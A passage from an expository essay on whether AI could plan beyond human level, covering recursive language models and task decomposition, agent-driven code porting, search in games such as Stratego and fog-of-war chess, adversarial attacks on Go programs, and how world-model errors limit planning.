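GPT-5 scored zero on the second task because the documents were 6 to 11 million tokens long and its context window held 272,000. Keeping the text outside the window accounts for most of the gain on the first two tasks, where the answer depends on a few passages. Recursion helps most on the last two, where the answer depends on almost all of the text. OpenCode, a coding agent that also kept the text in a file, scored 94 on the document task, more than any recursive version, but only 4.8 on comparing pairs.

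With one level of calls, a question cost between 11 and 99 cents on average, about the same as with the other methods. A typical run was cheaper than asking GPT-5 directly, but a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer pushed the average up. Deeper recursion can make a less reliable model perform worse. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, scored 48 on the line-labeling task with one level of calls and 26 with two. It often made syntax errors in its code, and with the second level its copies made them too.

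The most informative results for strategy come from a set of hard reasoning problems with interdependent parts. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 alone, a recursive version that had to work out how to divide the problems itself, and a recursive version that was given hints about how to divide them.

| Problems | GPT-5.2 alone | Recursive, finding its own split | Recursive, with hints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
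| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| All | 38.7% | 50.6% | 65.6% |

In mathematics and computer science, the recursive version did much worse than the same model working alone until it had the hints. That supports the view of HCH's critics that finding the right way to split a problem is often the hard part, at least for these two fields and this model. The gains in chess and logic are harder to interpret because the recursive version could also write and run code, which may explain some of its advantage.

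Models do seem able to learn how to split tasks. In the line-labeling task, adding worked examples to the prompt improved both GPT-5's first attempt at a split and its final score, even when the examples came from an unrelated task. The team also trained a small model with 8 billion parameters on 1,000 examples of a larger model working recursively. Its scores on the four tasks in the first table rose by a median of 28%, though its training included none of those tasks.

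### Does the skill carry over to new problems?

Those four tasks still resembled the training, because they all involved long texts. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more carefully what happens when problems change. They used arithmetic that keeps only the last digit of each result. To work out add(square(double(2)), 1), for example, a model doubles 2 to get 4, squares it to get 16, keeps the 6 and adds 1 to get 7. The team, three of whom had also proved the recursion theorem, trained two small models of the same design on the same worked solutions. One model could see the whole solution so far, and the other saw only the current subproblem and the answers to any calls it had made.

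Both models were almost perfect on problems like those in training. On problems whose worked solutions were 25% to 50% longer than the training limit, the recursive model got 99.3% right and the other model got 24.5%. At more than five times the limit, the recursive model got 76.4% and the other got 9.7%, close to the 10% or so expected from guessing a digit at random.

The model that saw everything had learned shortcuts. In one variant of the experiment, the researchers planted a number deep inside the worked solution, and during training it always matched the final answer. When the two no longer matched, this model gave the planted number 93% of the time and the right answer only 7%. The recursive model, which could not see the planted number when it gave its final answer, was right 87% of the time.

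So there is good evidence that hiding irrelevant context helps a model apply a method to longer problems. But the new problems were still arithmetic, and the function definitions determined how to split them. Yang and colleagues prove that a model restricted this way will keep giving correct answers when a familiar subproblem appears inside an unfamiliar problem. The proof doesn't cover new subproblems, and it assumes that the right answer to a subproblem depends only on what the model can see while solving it.

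That assumption fails when subproblems interact. A copy of the forklift planner that is given only the question of how many forklifts warehouses will buy can't be misled by irrelevant details about ports, but it also has no information about the rival's new contracts with the warehouse operators. Ought's judges lacked context in the same way with the film about activists, and LEAD's extra context helped because it filled this kind of gap. A planner has to identify which parts of the problem affect one another before it can decide what to hide from each worker.

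### Half a million lines of code

The port of Bun shows decomposition working on a large practical job. Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, had it translated from the programming language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so he is describing his employer's model.

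According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Sumner divided the work of rewriting Bun from Zig to Rust among four working copies of the code, with 16 instances of Claude working at once on each. They translated 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days. None of the new code compiled at first, meaning the computer could not turn it into a working program. Claude then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 compiler errors, one section of the program at a time.

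The whole effort took 11 days, and it relied on several kinds of checks:

- Two adversarial reviews, whose purpose was to find faults, examined each batch of changes before it went in.
- The compiler rejected code that broke Rust's rules, including code that looked fine on its own but did not fit with the rest.
- A test suite with a million assertions, or individual checks on what the program does, worked for the new version because it did not depend on the language Bun was written in.
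- Sumner read the agents' output by hand for most of the 11 days. In remarks quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), he says that when he found problems, he had Claude change the process that was producing them.

On July 19, Willison reported finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. He concluded that the Rust version of Bun was already running on millions of devices.

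Most of the plan came from the existing program, which was already divided into files and sections and specified what each one should do. Sumner supplied the rest by designing the workflows and revising them as he watched. The agents therefore had to find many local solutions, but they did not have to identify the parts of the problem.

The checks were also unusually good. The compiler reported within hours when two sections didn't fit together, and tests could catch differences in behavior between the new program and the old one. The forklift maker has no earlier market entry to compare with its new one, and if its price and plant size don't fit together, it may not find out until the factory is open.

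## How does simulating consequences produce play beyond human level?

The forklift maker can't build a factory as a test, but it can simulate building one many times. Programs that plan by simulation beat the best human players at chess, Go and several games with hidden information. Most of them simulate both during training, when they play millions of games against themselves, and during a real game, when they look ahead from the current position before each move.

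### Searching a tree of moves

The possible continuations of a chess position form a tree, in which each branch is a move that leads to a new position. Minimax, the oldest way to search this tree, assumes that both players will always choose their best move. The program looks a few moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches and works backward, taking the highest score on its own turns and the lowest on its opponent's. Alan Turing and David Champernowne wrote a chess program of this kind in 1948, with a scoring rule they devised by hand.

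Chess splits into subproblems very well. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) points out that a program can analyze any position independently of the rest of the game when both players see everything. Chess is still difficult because the number of possible sequences multiplies with every move, as in the forklift example.

AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind published in full in 2018, searches far fewer positions because a trained neural network guides it. For each position, the network outputs a policy, meaning a probability for every legal move, and a value, which estimates how the game will end. The network is therefore both the policy and the evaluator. The program uses them in a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search:

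1. Starting from the current position, the search follows the most promising move at each step until it reaches a position it has not examined before.
2. The network estimates the value of that position and suggests moves from it.
3. The search adds the estimate to the running average of every move on the path that led there.
4. After hundreds or thousands of these visits, the program plays the move that the search tried most often.

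To decide which move is most promising, the search gives each one a score:

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the move so far, P is the probability the policy gives it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of visits to the position, and c is a constant that controls how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and the search has visited a position 100 times. It has tried move A 80 times, with an average value of 0.50 and a policy probability of 0.6, so A scores 0.50 + 0.6 × 10/81 ≈ 0.57. It has tried move B 9 times, with an average of 0.45 and a probability of 0.2, so B scores 0.45 + 0.2 × 10/10 = 0.65. The search tries B next, although B's average is lower, because it has tried B far fewer times. If B keeps doing worse, its score will fall and the search will go back to A.

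AlphaZero begins training with a random network and the rules of the game. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) describes the training loop, in which the program plays itself and uses search to choose its moves. Because the search looks ahead, its choices are usually better than the network's first guess. Training then adjusts the network to bring its policy closer to the search's choices and its value closer to the actual result of the game. A better network improves the next search, which produces better games to learn from. AlphaZero reached a superhuman level at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi this way, without studying any human games.

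### Learning the rules as well

AlphaZero's search needs the rules to compute which position each move leads to. MuZero, which DeepMind described in 2020, instead learns a world model to use in its search. One part of its network turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers. A second part predicts the next list and any immediate reward from that list and a possible move. A third part computes a policy and a value from a list. The search runs on these lists rather than on real positions.

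During training, MuZero starts from a position in a finished game and predicts several steps ahead, and the network is then adjusted to correct errors in its predicted rewards, values and policies. The lists of numbers it uses to represent positions don't need enough detail to redraw the board, only what affects the choice of move. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and also learned to play dozens of Atari video games.

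This brought planning closer to situations where nobody can write down the rules. But MuZero trained on the real games, which it could restart at will and which always gave the correct result. A learned model also makes errors, which may grow as a rollout gets longer.

### Why hidden information is harder

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, including a Flag, and tries to capture the other player's Flag. Each player can arrange their pieces in more than 10^33 ways. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players learn what the two pieces are, and the higher-ranking one usually survives.

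A bluff shows why a program can't treat each Stratego position as a separate subproblem. Suppose a player marches a weak piece toward the enemy as if it were strong. The opponent will retreat if the player usually does this only with strong pieces, but will attack if the player does it with weak ones all the time. The value of the bluff therefore depends on what the player would have done with a different piece, in a situation that may never arise in this game. A good player also has to decide partly at random when to bluff, because an opponent could learn any fixed rule.

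The programs that beat professional poker players in the 2010s dealt with this by reasoning about all the possible hidden cards together. That was feasible because a Texas hold'em player has only 1,326 possible hands, but it isn't with 10^33 arrangements.

### How Ataraxos plays Stratego

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, the first program to beat the best human player at Stratego. One of its networks arranges the pieces, another chooses moves and estimates the result of the game, and a third predicts the opponent's hidden pieces.

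The first two networks learned by playing 163 million games against themselves. With hidden information, this kind of training can cycle through the same strategies. In rock–paper–scissors, a player who learns to beat rock switches to paper, which makes scissors the best reply, which makes rock good again. Ataraxos avoids this by limiting how much its policy can change in one update and by pulling it toward random play. The updates start large and the pull starts strong, and both weaken together, so the program learns quickly at first and keeps improving later. The team also trained the move network only on moves that turned out much better or worse than predicted, which made each round of training about 2.5 times faster.

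The third network, the belief network, learned from games between copies of the finished program. The simulator stored the identity of every hidden piece, so it could supply the right answers. Training all the networks cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices.

During a game, Ataraxos chooses each move as follows:

1. The belief network generates possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces, with likelier arrangements appearing more often. If there are 20 legal moves, it generates about 50 arrangements.
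2. The program tries every legal move in every arrangement. After each one, it plays another 39 moves, with the move network choosing for both sides. This makes 1,000 rollouts in total, each 40 moves deep.
3. The network estimates the result from the last position of each rollout, and the program averages these estimates for each legal move.
4. The program shifts its policy toward the moves with the highest averages, then picks a move at random according to the new probabilities.

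An invented example with only three possible arrangements shows how the averaging works. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

| | Arrangement 1 | Arrangement 2 | Arrangement 3 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| Value of move A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| Value of move B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.58 |

Move A is much better in the most likely arrangement, but move B has the higher average. The choice depends on how good the guesses are. If the first arrangement had a probability of 0.6 and the other two kept their proportions, A would be better, averaging about 0.60 to B's 0.58.

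Ataraxos doesn't simply play the move with the highest average. Its new probability for a move a is proportional to

[ e^q(a) × ρ(a)^α × π(a)^β ]^(1/(α + β))

Here q(a) is the average value from the rollouts, π(a) is the probability that the move network gave the move, and ρ(a) is its probability under random play. The constants α = 0.002 and β = 0.02 set how close the result stays to random play and to the move network's probabilities. If the move network and random play each gave A and B equal probability, B's advantage of 0.05 would make it about ten times as likely as A, since e^(0.05/0.022) ≈ 9.7. If the network had instead made A ten times as likely as B, the rollouts would raise B's chance only to slightly more than even.

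Staying tied to the trained policy turns out to be essential.

### How much does looking ahead add?

Sokota and colleagues measured the strength of several versions of Ataraxos in Elo points, which are also used to rate chess players. The times are for one advanced graphics processor.

| Version | Elo | Seconds per move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 2095 | 0.004 |
| 200 rollouts, 10 moves deep | 2169 | 0.26 |
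| 1,000 rollouts, 10 moves deep | 2189 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 rollouts, 40 moves deep | 2218 | 1.26 |
| As above, but guessing hidden pieces as if the opponent played at random | 2148 | 1.07 |
| As above, with the belief network but no tie to the trained policy | 1733 | 1.26 |

The full search added 123 Elo points, which normally means scoring about 67% against the version without search. The team warns that Elo is a rough guide in Stratego because so much of good play is random. The smallest search added 74 points. With 1,000 rollouts each, the difference between searching 10 and 40 moves deep is within the margin of error.

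Most of Ataraxos's strength comes from the games it simulated during training, which taught its move network to choose good moves almost instantly. Looking ahead during a game makes it somewhat stronger.

The last row shows that searching without the tie to the trained policy made Ataraxos far weaker than not searching at all. The rollouts simulate an opponent that plays like the move network, so an unrestrained search finds moves that exploit that network's quirks but fail against other opponents. A forklift planner could make the same mistake by choosing the plan that best exploits a simulated rival.

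### The match against Pim Niemeijer

Sokota and colleagues tested Ataraxos, using the full search, in 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four Stratego world championships and been ranked first for more than 600 weeks. Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer earned $100 for each win and $50 for each draw on top of a $1,000 fee. The games took place over three weeks, and he knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

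These results are much stronger than those of DeepNash, DeepMind's Stratego program from 2022. DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on a website that few top players still used by then. It later won 19 games and lost 9 at the 2023 world championship, where most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it, including Niemeijer. Its training took about 5.5 billion games and would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices.

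Players noticed that Ataraxos did things experts avoid. It often put its Flag in a back corner, which people consider hard to defend, and tried some bluffs they consider far too risky. It also moved its pieces in ways that made them difficult to identify.

Ataraxos is clearly better than the best individual player under tournament conditions. This is a weaker result than beating the best human group with its usual tools. Niemeijer could prepare between games, but he played each game alone, with 15 minutes on his clock and three extra seconds per move.

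The same design worked in other games. In Barrage Stratego, which has eight pieces a side, the version without search beat Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21, with 3 draws. The version with search then beat him by 31 to 14, with 5 draws, even though the first 50 games had given him a chance to learn the program's style. With so few games, some of that improvement could be luck. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, the team's average score rose with each additional player who used search. The program also beat the best earlier programs at *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third.

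### Searching in the fog

Zhang and Sandholm's program, Obscuro, relies much more on search during the game. It plays fog-of-war chess, in which players see only the squares their own pieces can move to and win by capturing the king. A player often can't tell which of a million positions is the real one.

This gets worse because a move may depend on what the opponent believes, which depends on what the opponent thinks the player believes, and so on. Zhang and Sandholm give an example of two positions that look unrelated but are connected by nine levels of such reasoning. Following every connection could mean considering 10^18 positions.

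Obscuro cuts this chain short. It leaves out a position if it knows that the opponent knows that it knows the position isn't the real one. Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that this can occasionally remove something relevant, but it works well in practice. Each turn then goes as follows:

1. Obscuro lists every position that fits what it has seen and picks up to a few hundred of them at random.
2. It builds a tree of possible moves from these positions and from its analysis on the previous turn.
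3. It looks for an approximate equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player could improve by changing only their own.
4. It extends the tree where play under those strategies is likely to lead, while also trying some other moves, and solves the tree again. It repeats this until its time runs out.

Obscuro's evaluator comes from Stockfish, a program for ordinary chess, where both players can see the whole board. Obscuro therefore needed no self-play training of its own, and it ran on a consumer computer. It won 97 of 100 games against people of varying skill, then beat the top-ranked player 16–4. As with Ataraxos, that match was against one person and used fast games, with three minutes per player and two extra seconds per move.

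Zhang and Sandholm replaced the Stockfish evaluator in Obscuro with a simple rule that counted pieces and visible squares. The full Obscuro scored 82% against this version, so the evaluator contributes a lot. But the simple version still scored 55% against the best previous program, which shows that the improved search also helps.

More thinking time had diminishing returns. A side with half a second per move scored 56.7% against one with a quarter of a second, but a side with 16 seconds scored only 52.3% against one with 8. A planner with ten times the computing power of its rival would probably plan better, but it might gain more from a better evaluator.

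### How to beat a superhuman Go program

A program can beat every human champion and still have a weakness that an amateur can exploit. The best-known example is KataGo, a freely available Go program that works much like AlphaZero. *Adversarial policies in Go* summarizes work by Wang, Gleave, Tseng and colleagues, who trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo when KataGo was searching enough to play at a superhuman level.

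Go players place stones to surround territory and capture groups of enemy stones. The adversary builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but doesn't, and its estimate of its own chances stays high until long after it has lost. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs, but an amateur can copy its strategy.

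Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses. KataGo's developers had already added positions from the attack to its training games. The researchers put another version through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo trained to correct them. They also built a new Go program with a transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the usual kind caused the vulnerability. Then they trained new attackers against each of the three programs.

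| Version attacked | Visits per move | Games lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo in 2022, with no defense | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on attack positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo needs about 64 visits per move to play at a superhuman level, and the defended versions used roughly a thousand times as many. Training the attacker that won 42% of its games took about a quarter of the computing power used to train its opponent.

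The defenses did make attacks harder. After training on attack positions, KataGo never lost to the original adversary. More search also helped. *Beyond the Board*, an article by the research institute FAR.AI about the same experiments, reports that one attacker's win rate against the December 2023 KataGo fell from 65% to 27% when the number of visits rose from 4,096 to 65,536. But search can't remove the problem if the evaluator makes the same mistake in every position searched, because averaging the estimates doesn't correct an error they all share. Voting among copies of a language model has the same limitation.

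Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays copies of itself rarely faces a strategy it would never use, and the strategy it handles worst may be a bad one. They suggest that training against many different opponents, or using methods like DeepNash's that aim for an equilibrium, might do better. Ataraxos's training has a similar aim, but its 20 games against one person are a much weaker test than games against an attacker trained to beat it.

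For a strategic planner, this matters more than average performance because rivals in business and war look for weaknesses and repeat whatever works. However, KataGo's attackers could play as many practice games as they liked and query its network while planning their moves, and a rival firm usually couldn't do either.

### Games that defeat self-play

In some simple games, such as Nim, self-play makes very little progress. Nim players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player can find the best move with a short calculation, by writing the size of each heap in binary and choosing a move that leaves an even number of ones in every column. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101 in binary), only the middle column has an odd number of ones. Taking two counters from the first heap leaves 001, 100 and 101, where every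 column is even, and the opponent can't win against correct play.

*Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) found that an AlphaZero-style program could play Nim well only with fewer than ten heaps. The network has to learn whether a count is odd or even, which is difficult for neural networks. Someone who sees most of a chess or Go board can usually make a reasonable guess about who is ahead, but hiding even a small part of a Nim position can make the rest useless as a guide, because one counter can change who is winning.

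This breaks AlphaZero's training loop. On a large board, the network's values are no better than guesses, so the search averages unreliable values. The moves it chooses are then poor training examples for the network, and the next search is no better. Near the end of a game, the search can still find the right moves by checking every continuation.

Kong and colleagues looked for the same problem in Connect Four and Chomp, two games where an exact solver could check every move. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a grid, along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the top-left square loses. They distinguish superhuman play, which beats strong opponents, from perfect play, which finds a best move in every position. Standard AlphaZero played none of its 60 Connect Four games perfectly, and none of its 60 games on each of two rectangular Chomp boards. It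 chose a best move 79% of the time in the Connect Four games, but only 59% of the time in Connect Four positions reached by random moves.

Adding the solver's answers to the training helped a lot in Chomp, where the program then played perfectly in all 60 games on one board and in 34 of 60 on the other. It still never played a perfect game of Connect Four. This remedy also requires someone to know the best moves already, which nobody does in strategic planning.

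These results show that self-play can stall even when the simulator is exact and the best strategy is simple. They don't rule out superhuman planning, since a planner can beat the best human groups without being perfect. Most strategic problems are also probably more like chess than Nim, because a partial view of them usually gives some information about the whole.

### What the simulators provide

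The successful programs all had fast, exact simulators. Stratego's rules determine the result of each attack, so a rollout could mispredict the opponent's choices but not the effect of a move. Ataraxos's simulator could run millions of moves a second, and training used 208 billion of them. Every game also ended in a clear win, loss or draw, which gave the evaluator a reliable result to learn from.

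The simulator also revealed the hidden information afterward, and the belief network learned to guess it by training on those answers. The forklift maker may never learn what its rival was hiding, so it has no comparable answers to train on.

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the players take turns going first. Ataraxos could therefore beat Niemeijer without a model of how he plays. This guarantee doesn't extend to games among several players, such as Diplomacy, or to markets, where two firms can both profit, or can both lose money in a price war.

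Sokota and colleagues conclude that their approach is now practical for many strategic problems if someone can build a fast, accurate simulator. For the forklift maker, speed might be manageable. If simulating five years of the market took one second, a thousand computers could complete 163 million runs in about two days. Accuracy is harder to achieve. If the simulator left out long-term contracts, the planner would not encounter them in any of those runs.

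## How accurate must the world model be?

Every model of a market contains errors. A simulator of the forklift market, for example, might leave out long-term contracts. An error does more harm the further ahead the planner looks and the more plans it compares. Some errors are harmless because they don't change which plan comes out best.

### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma limits how far off a plan's predicted value can be, based on the error in each one-step prediction. That error is measured by total variation, the largest difference between the predicted and true probabilities of any event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability across all possible outcomes. If the true chances that the rival will cut, hold or raise its prices next quarter are 30%, 60% and 10%, and the model gives 35%, 56% and 9%, the differences are 5, 4 and 1 percentage points, so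 the total variation is 5 points, or 0.05.

Now suppose that no one-step prediction is off by more than ε, that each step has a payoff between 0 and 1, and that the model knows the payoff of every action in every situation. The limit follows in five steps:

1. The plan starts from the same situation in reality and in the model, so the first payoff is correct.
2. The first prediction may be wrong. If it is off by at most ε, it is possible to pair real runs with simulated ones so that no more than a share ε of the pairs end up in different situations.
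3. Each later prediction separates at most another ε of the pairs. After t predictions, no more than tε of them have separated.
4. The next payoffs of a separated pair differ by at most 1, so the average payoff after t predictions is off by at most tε.
5. A plan with H steps collects payoffs after 0, 1, 2 and so on up to H − 1 predictions. The errors add up to at most

ε × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (H − 1)) = εH(H − 1)/2

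With ε = 0.01, the value of a ten-step plan can be off by 0.45 out of a possible 10, and the value of a hundred-step plan can be off by 49.5 out of a possible 100. The possible error grows 110 times larger when the horizon becomes ten times longer.

Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published the original lemma in 2002. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) points out that the usual proof overcounts, because a pair that has already separated can't separate again. It corrects the limit for a hundred steps to about 36.6 and shows that this can't be lowered further. In its example, the true reward is 1 at every step forever, but the model includes a small chance at each step that the reward drops permanently to 0. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that any improvement now has to come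 from training simulators differently.

Choosing between plans can double the loss, because the model's estimates may be too high for the chosen plan and too low for the best one. Over a hundred steps, the lemma then allows a loss of 73 out of 100, which is a very weak guarantee.

These are worst cases, which assume every mistake does as much damage as possible to the rest of the plan. Real mistakes are often partial or temporary. If the simulator predicts that a port will order forklifts in March and the order comes in June, the simulated and real events soon look alike again. Errors also matter only in situations the plan leads to. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) states the lemma in terms of the average error over the situations a policy visits, which may be far smaller than the largest error anywhere. And if the simulator overstates the profit from every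 option by $10 million, their ranking stays the same.

Still, 1% is a very small error for a model of a rival. In the forklift example, estimating a 30% chance of a price cut when the true chance was 60% would be an error of 0.3. If every quarterly prediction were that far off, the corrected limit over twenty quarters would be 16.7 out of 20.

### Why search makes it worse

Suppose a planner has 100 plans that would each earn $50 million, and the model's estimates are typically off by $10 million in either direction. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best-looking plan will appear to be worth about $75 million. With a million plans, that rises to about $99 million. The model's estimates are right on average, but the planner picks the plan that the model overestimates most. Researchers call this model exploitation.

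Real plans differ in quality, so a high estimate is usually some evidence that a plan is good. But *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that exploitable models are very hard to avoid. It defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the reverse of their true order. If the planner can make any small change to its policy, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies correctly or gives them all the same value. Limiting the search to nearly optimal policies doesn't help. The theorem doesn't show how much worse a plan such a reversal could lead to or whether a search would find one, and it covers only problems with a finite number of situations and actions.

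When a world model has errors, searching longer can produce worse plans. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested planners that use learned world models to control simulated robots and other moving agents. In one task, the agent had to get through a door in a wall. The planner drew 300 action sequences at random, kept the 30 that the model predicted would end closest to the goal, and drew the next 300 from around those. Its plans worked on 56% of the problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the model predicted better and better results.

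The model's predictions were almost no help in spotting the bad plans. Given one plan that would fail and one that would succeed, someone using the predictions would identify the failure 51% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Tian and colleagues traced the problem in this task to training data in which the recorded positions didn't match the images.

Longer search didn't always do this much harm. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, but in the other six it failed on no more than 8%. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) also found that planners consistently overestimated their returns, but found no evidence that a planner using gradients to improve its plans exploited the model more than a planner sampling plans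 at random. A planner that searches a learned model may therefore be sound or badly flawed, and its developers have to carry out some of its plans to find out which.

### Planning with a flawed model

**Short rollouts.** Looking less far ahead gives errors less time to build up. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calculates a "safe horizon", within which the model and reality can't rank two policies in opposite orders by more than a chosen tolerance τ each. If one-step predictions are off by at most ε, the safe horizon is

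[ (1 + τ) + √((1 − τ)² + 4τ/ε) ] / 2

With a model error of ε = 0.01 and a tolerance of one step's maximum payoff, the horizon is 11 steps. This is an average, because the paper discounts later payoffs, which has the same effect as giving every step a fixed chance of being the last. A model ten times as accurate extends the horizon only to about 33 steps. For the forklift model with an error of 0.3, the horizon is less than three quarters of a year.

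When a rollout stops early, an evaluator must estimate the value of the situation it has reached, which moves part of the difficulty to the evaluator. A factory that loses money for two years and then earns a lot will look bad in a one-year rollout unless the evaluator accounts for those later earnings.

A planner can train several models on different samples of the data and compare their predictions. When the models disagree widely about a situation, the data usually contain little information about it, so the planner can lower the scores of plans that lead there. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) describes two systems that aim for this kind of caution. MOReL discourages policies from entering uncertain situations, and MOPO subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. But the models may all share the same mistake, like the copies voting on the rival's response. Penalizing uncertainty also lowers the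 scores of untried strategies, and the best strategy may be among them.

Replanning after each step clears accumulated prediction errors, because each new plan starts from the real situation the planner observes. In a task where a simulated robot arm had to move a cube, Tian and colleagues' standard planner succeeded 64% of the time when it carried out a whole plan at once and 70% when it replanned along the way. Their own remedy raised the success rate with replanning to 81%. It uses a small network to infer which actions would produce the predicted changes, and penalizes plans whose actions don't match.

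Replanning works best when actions are easy to reverse. The forklift maker can change its prices every quarter, but it may already have built the factory by the time it learns it overestimated demand.

**Modeling only what matters.** A model can predict the wrong outcomes and still give the right value. Suppose a bid for a contract is equally likely to earn $100 million or nothing, and the model predicts $50 million with certainty. The total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions is 1, the maximum, because the model gives no probability to either possible outcome. But if the firm cares only about expected profit, the model still gives the bid the correct value.

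Christopher Grimm and colleagues developed this idea in 2020 as the value equivalence principle. For a chosen set of policies and ways of valuing situations, two models are value-equivalent if they always predict the same total for the immediate payoff plus the expected value of the next situation. MuZero's lists of numbers similarly need to contain only what affects the choice of move. A strategic planner could likewise leave the color of the rival's forklifts and most of the rival's staff out of its model.

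The model can be relied on only within the chosen set. If the board starts to worry about bankruptcy, the model that replaced a gamble with a certain $50 million becomes dangerous because it omits the gamble's risk. A wide search may also reach policies outside the set, where there is no reason to expect the model to be accurate.

### Chaos and long horizons

Even a perfect model can't predict far ahead in a chaotic system, where tiny differences in the starting conditions grow exponentially. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz noticed this in the early 1960s when he restarted a simple weather simulation from a printout. He typed 0.506 instead of the full value, 0.506127, and the simulated weather soon looked nothing like the first run.

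If a small difference d doubles every T months, after t months it has grown to about

d × 2^(t/T)

Suppose errors double every month, the planner measures the starting situation to within 1%, and its forecast is useless once the error reaches 30%. The forecast then lasts about five months. Measuring a hundred times more accurately extends that to about eleven and a half months. Each further extension of about six and a half months requires measurements another hundred times more accurate, so more data and computing power soon add little foresight.

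Total variation is a poor measure of accuracy here. If the market will certainly buy 3,000 forklifts and the model predicts exactly 3,001, the total variation is 1, the maximum, even though the mistake is harmless. A better measure would depend on whether the extra forklift stays a small error or leads to a very different market five years later.

It isn't clear how chaotic markets and wars are. A small event, such as a director's illness during a takeover, can matter a great deal, but some trends survive most accidents. A planner that can't predict the day of a storm next year can still predict that winter will be colder than summer and buy heating fuel. Similarly, it may be able to estimate how many forklifts a growing country will need without knowing which warehouses will order them. It can also choose plans that do reasonably well in most possible futures and revise them before errors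 grow large.

Chaos also limits how well human groups can predict, so it doesn't rule out a machine that plans better than they do. But it reduces how much the machine could gain from predicting particular events far ahead.

### Must a good planner contain a world model?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of the world, even if it was trained without a separate one. Some researchers have hoped to avoid the problems above by training agents to learn what to do without such a model.

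Their goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or choices between such sequences. The agent's failure rate δ measures how far its chance of success falls short of the best possible. If an agent stays within that failure rate on all such goals, someone who only sees what it does can work out the probability P that an action leads to a given situation, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

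Suppose P is 30% and the agent's chance of success is never more than 10% below the best possible. If each goal has 100 subgoals, the estimate is within about 7 percentage points of P. With 10,000 subgoals, it is within 0.7 percentage points.

The method offers the agent bets. Someone tells it to take an action 100 times and to choose between two goals: getting a particular result at most k times, or getting it more than k times. The agent's first move shows which goal it has chosen. A competent agent chooses "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. An agent that switches when k is around 30 must in effect have learned that the chance of that result is about 30%.

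The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of situations, and the agent can get from any of them to any other.
- The probabilities never change.
- The agent has at least two possible actions, sees the whole situation, and doesn't choose at random.
- The goals have more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that is perfect at immediate, one-step goals need not contain a model at all.

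They also trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 situations and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions, but the recovered model still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything and to agents that choose partly at random, provided the failure rate is below one half. It also shows that far fewer goals are enough.

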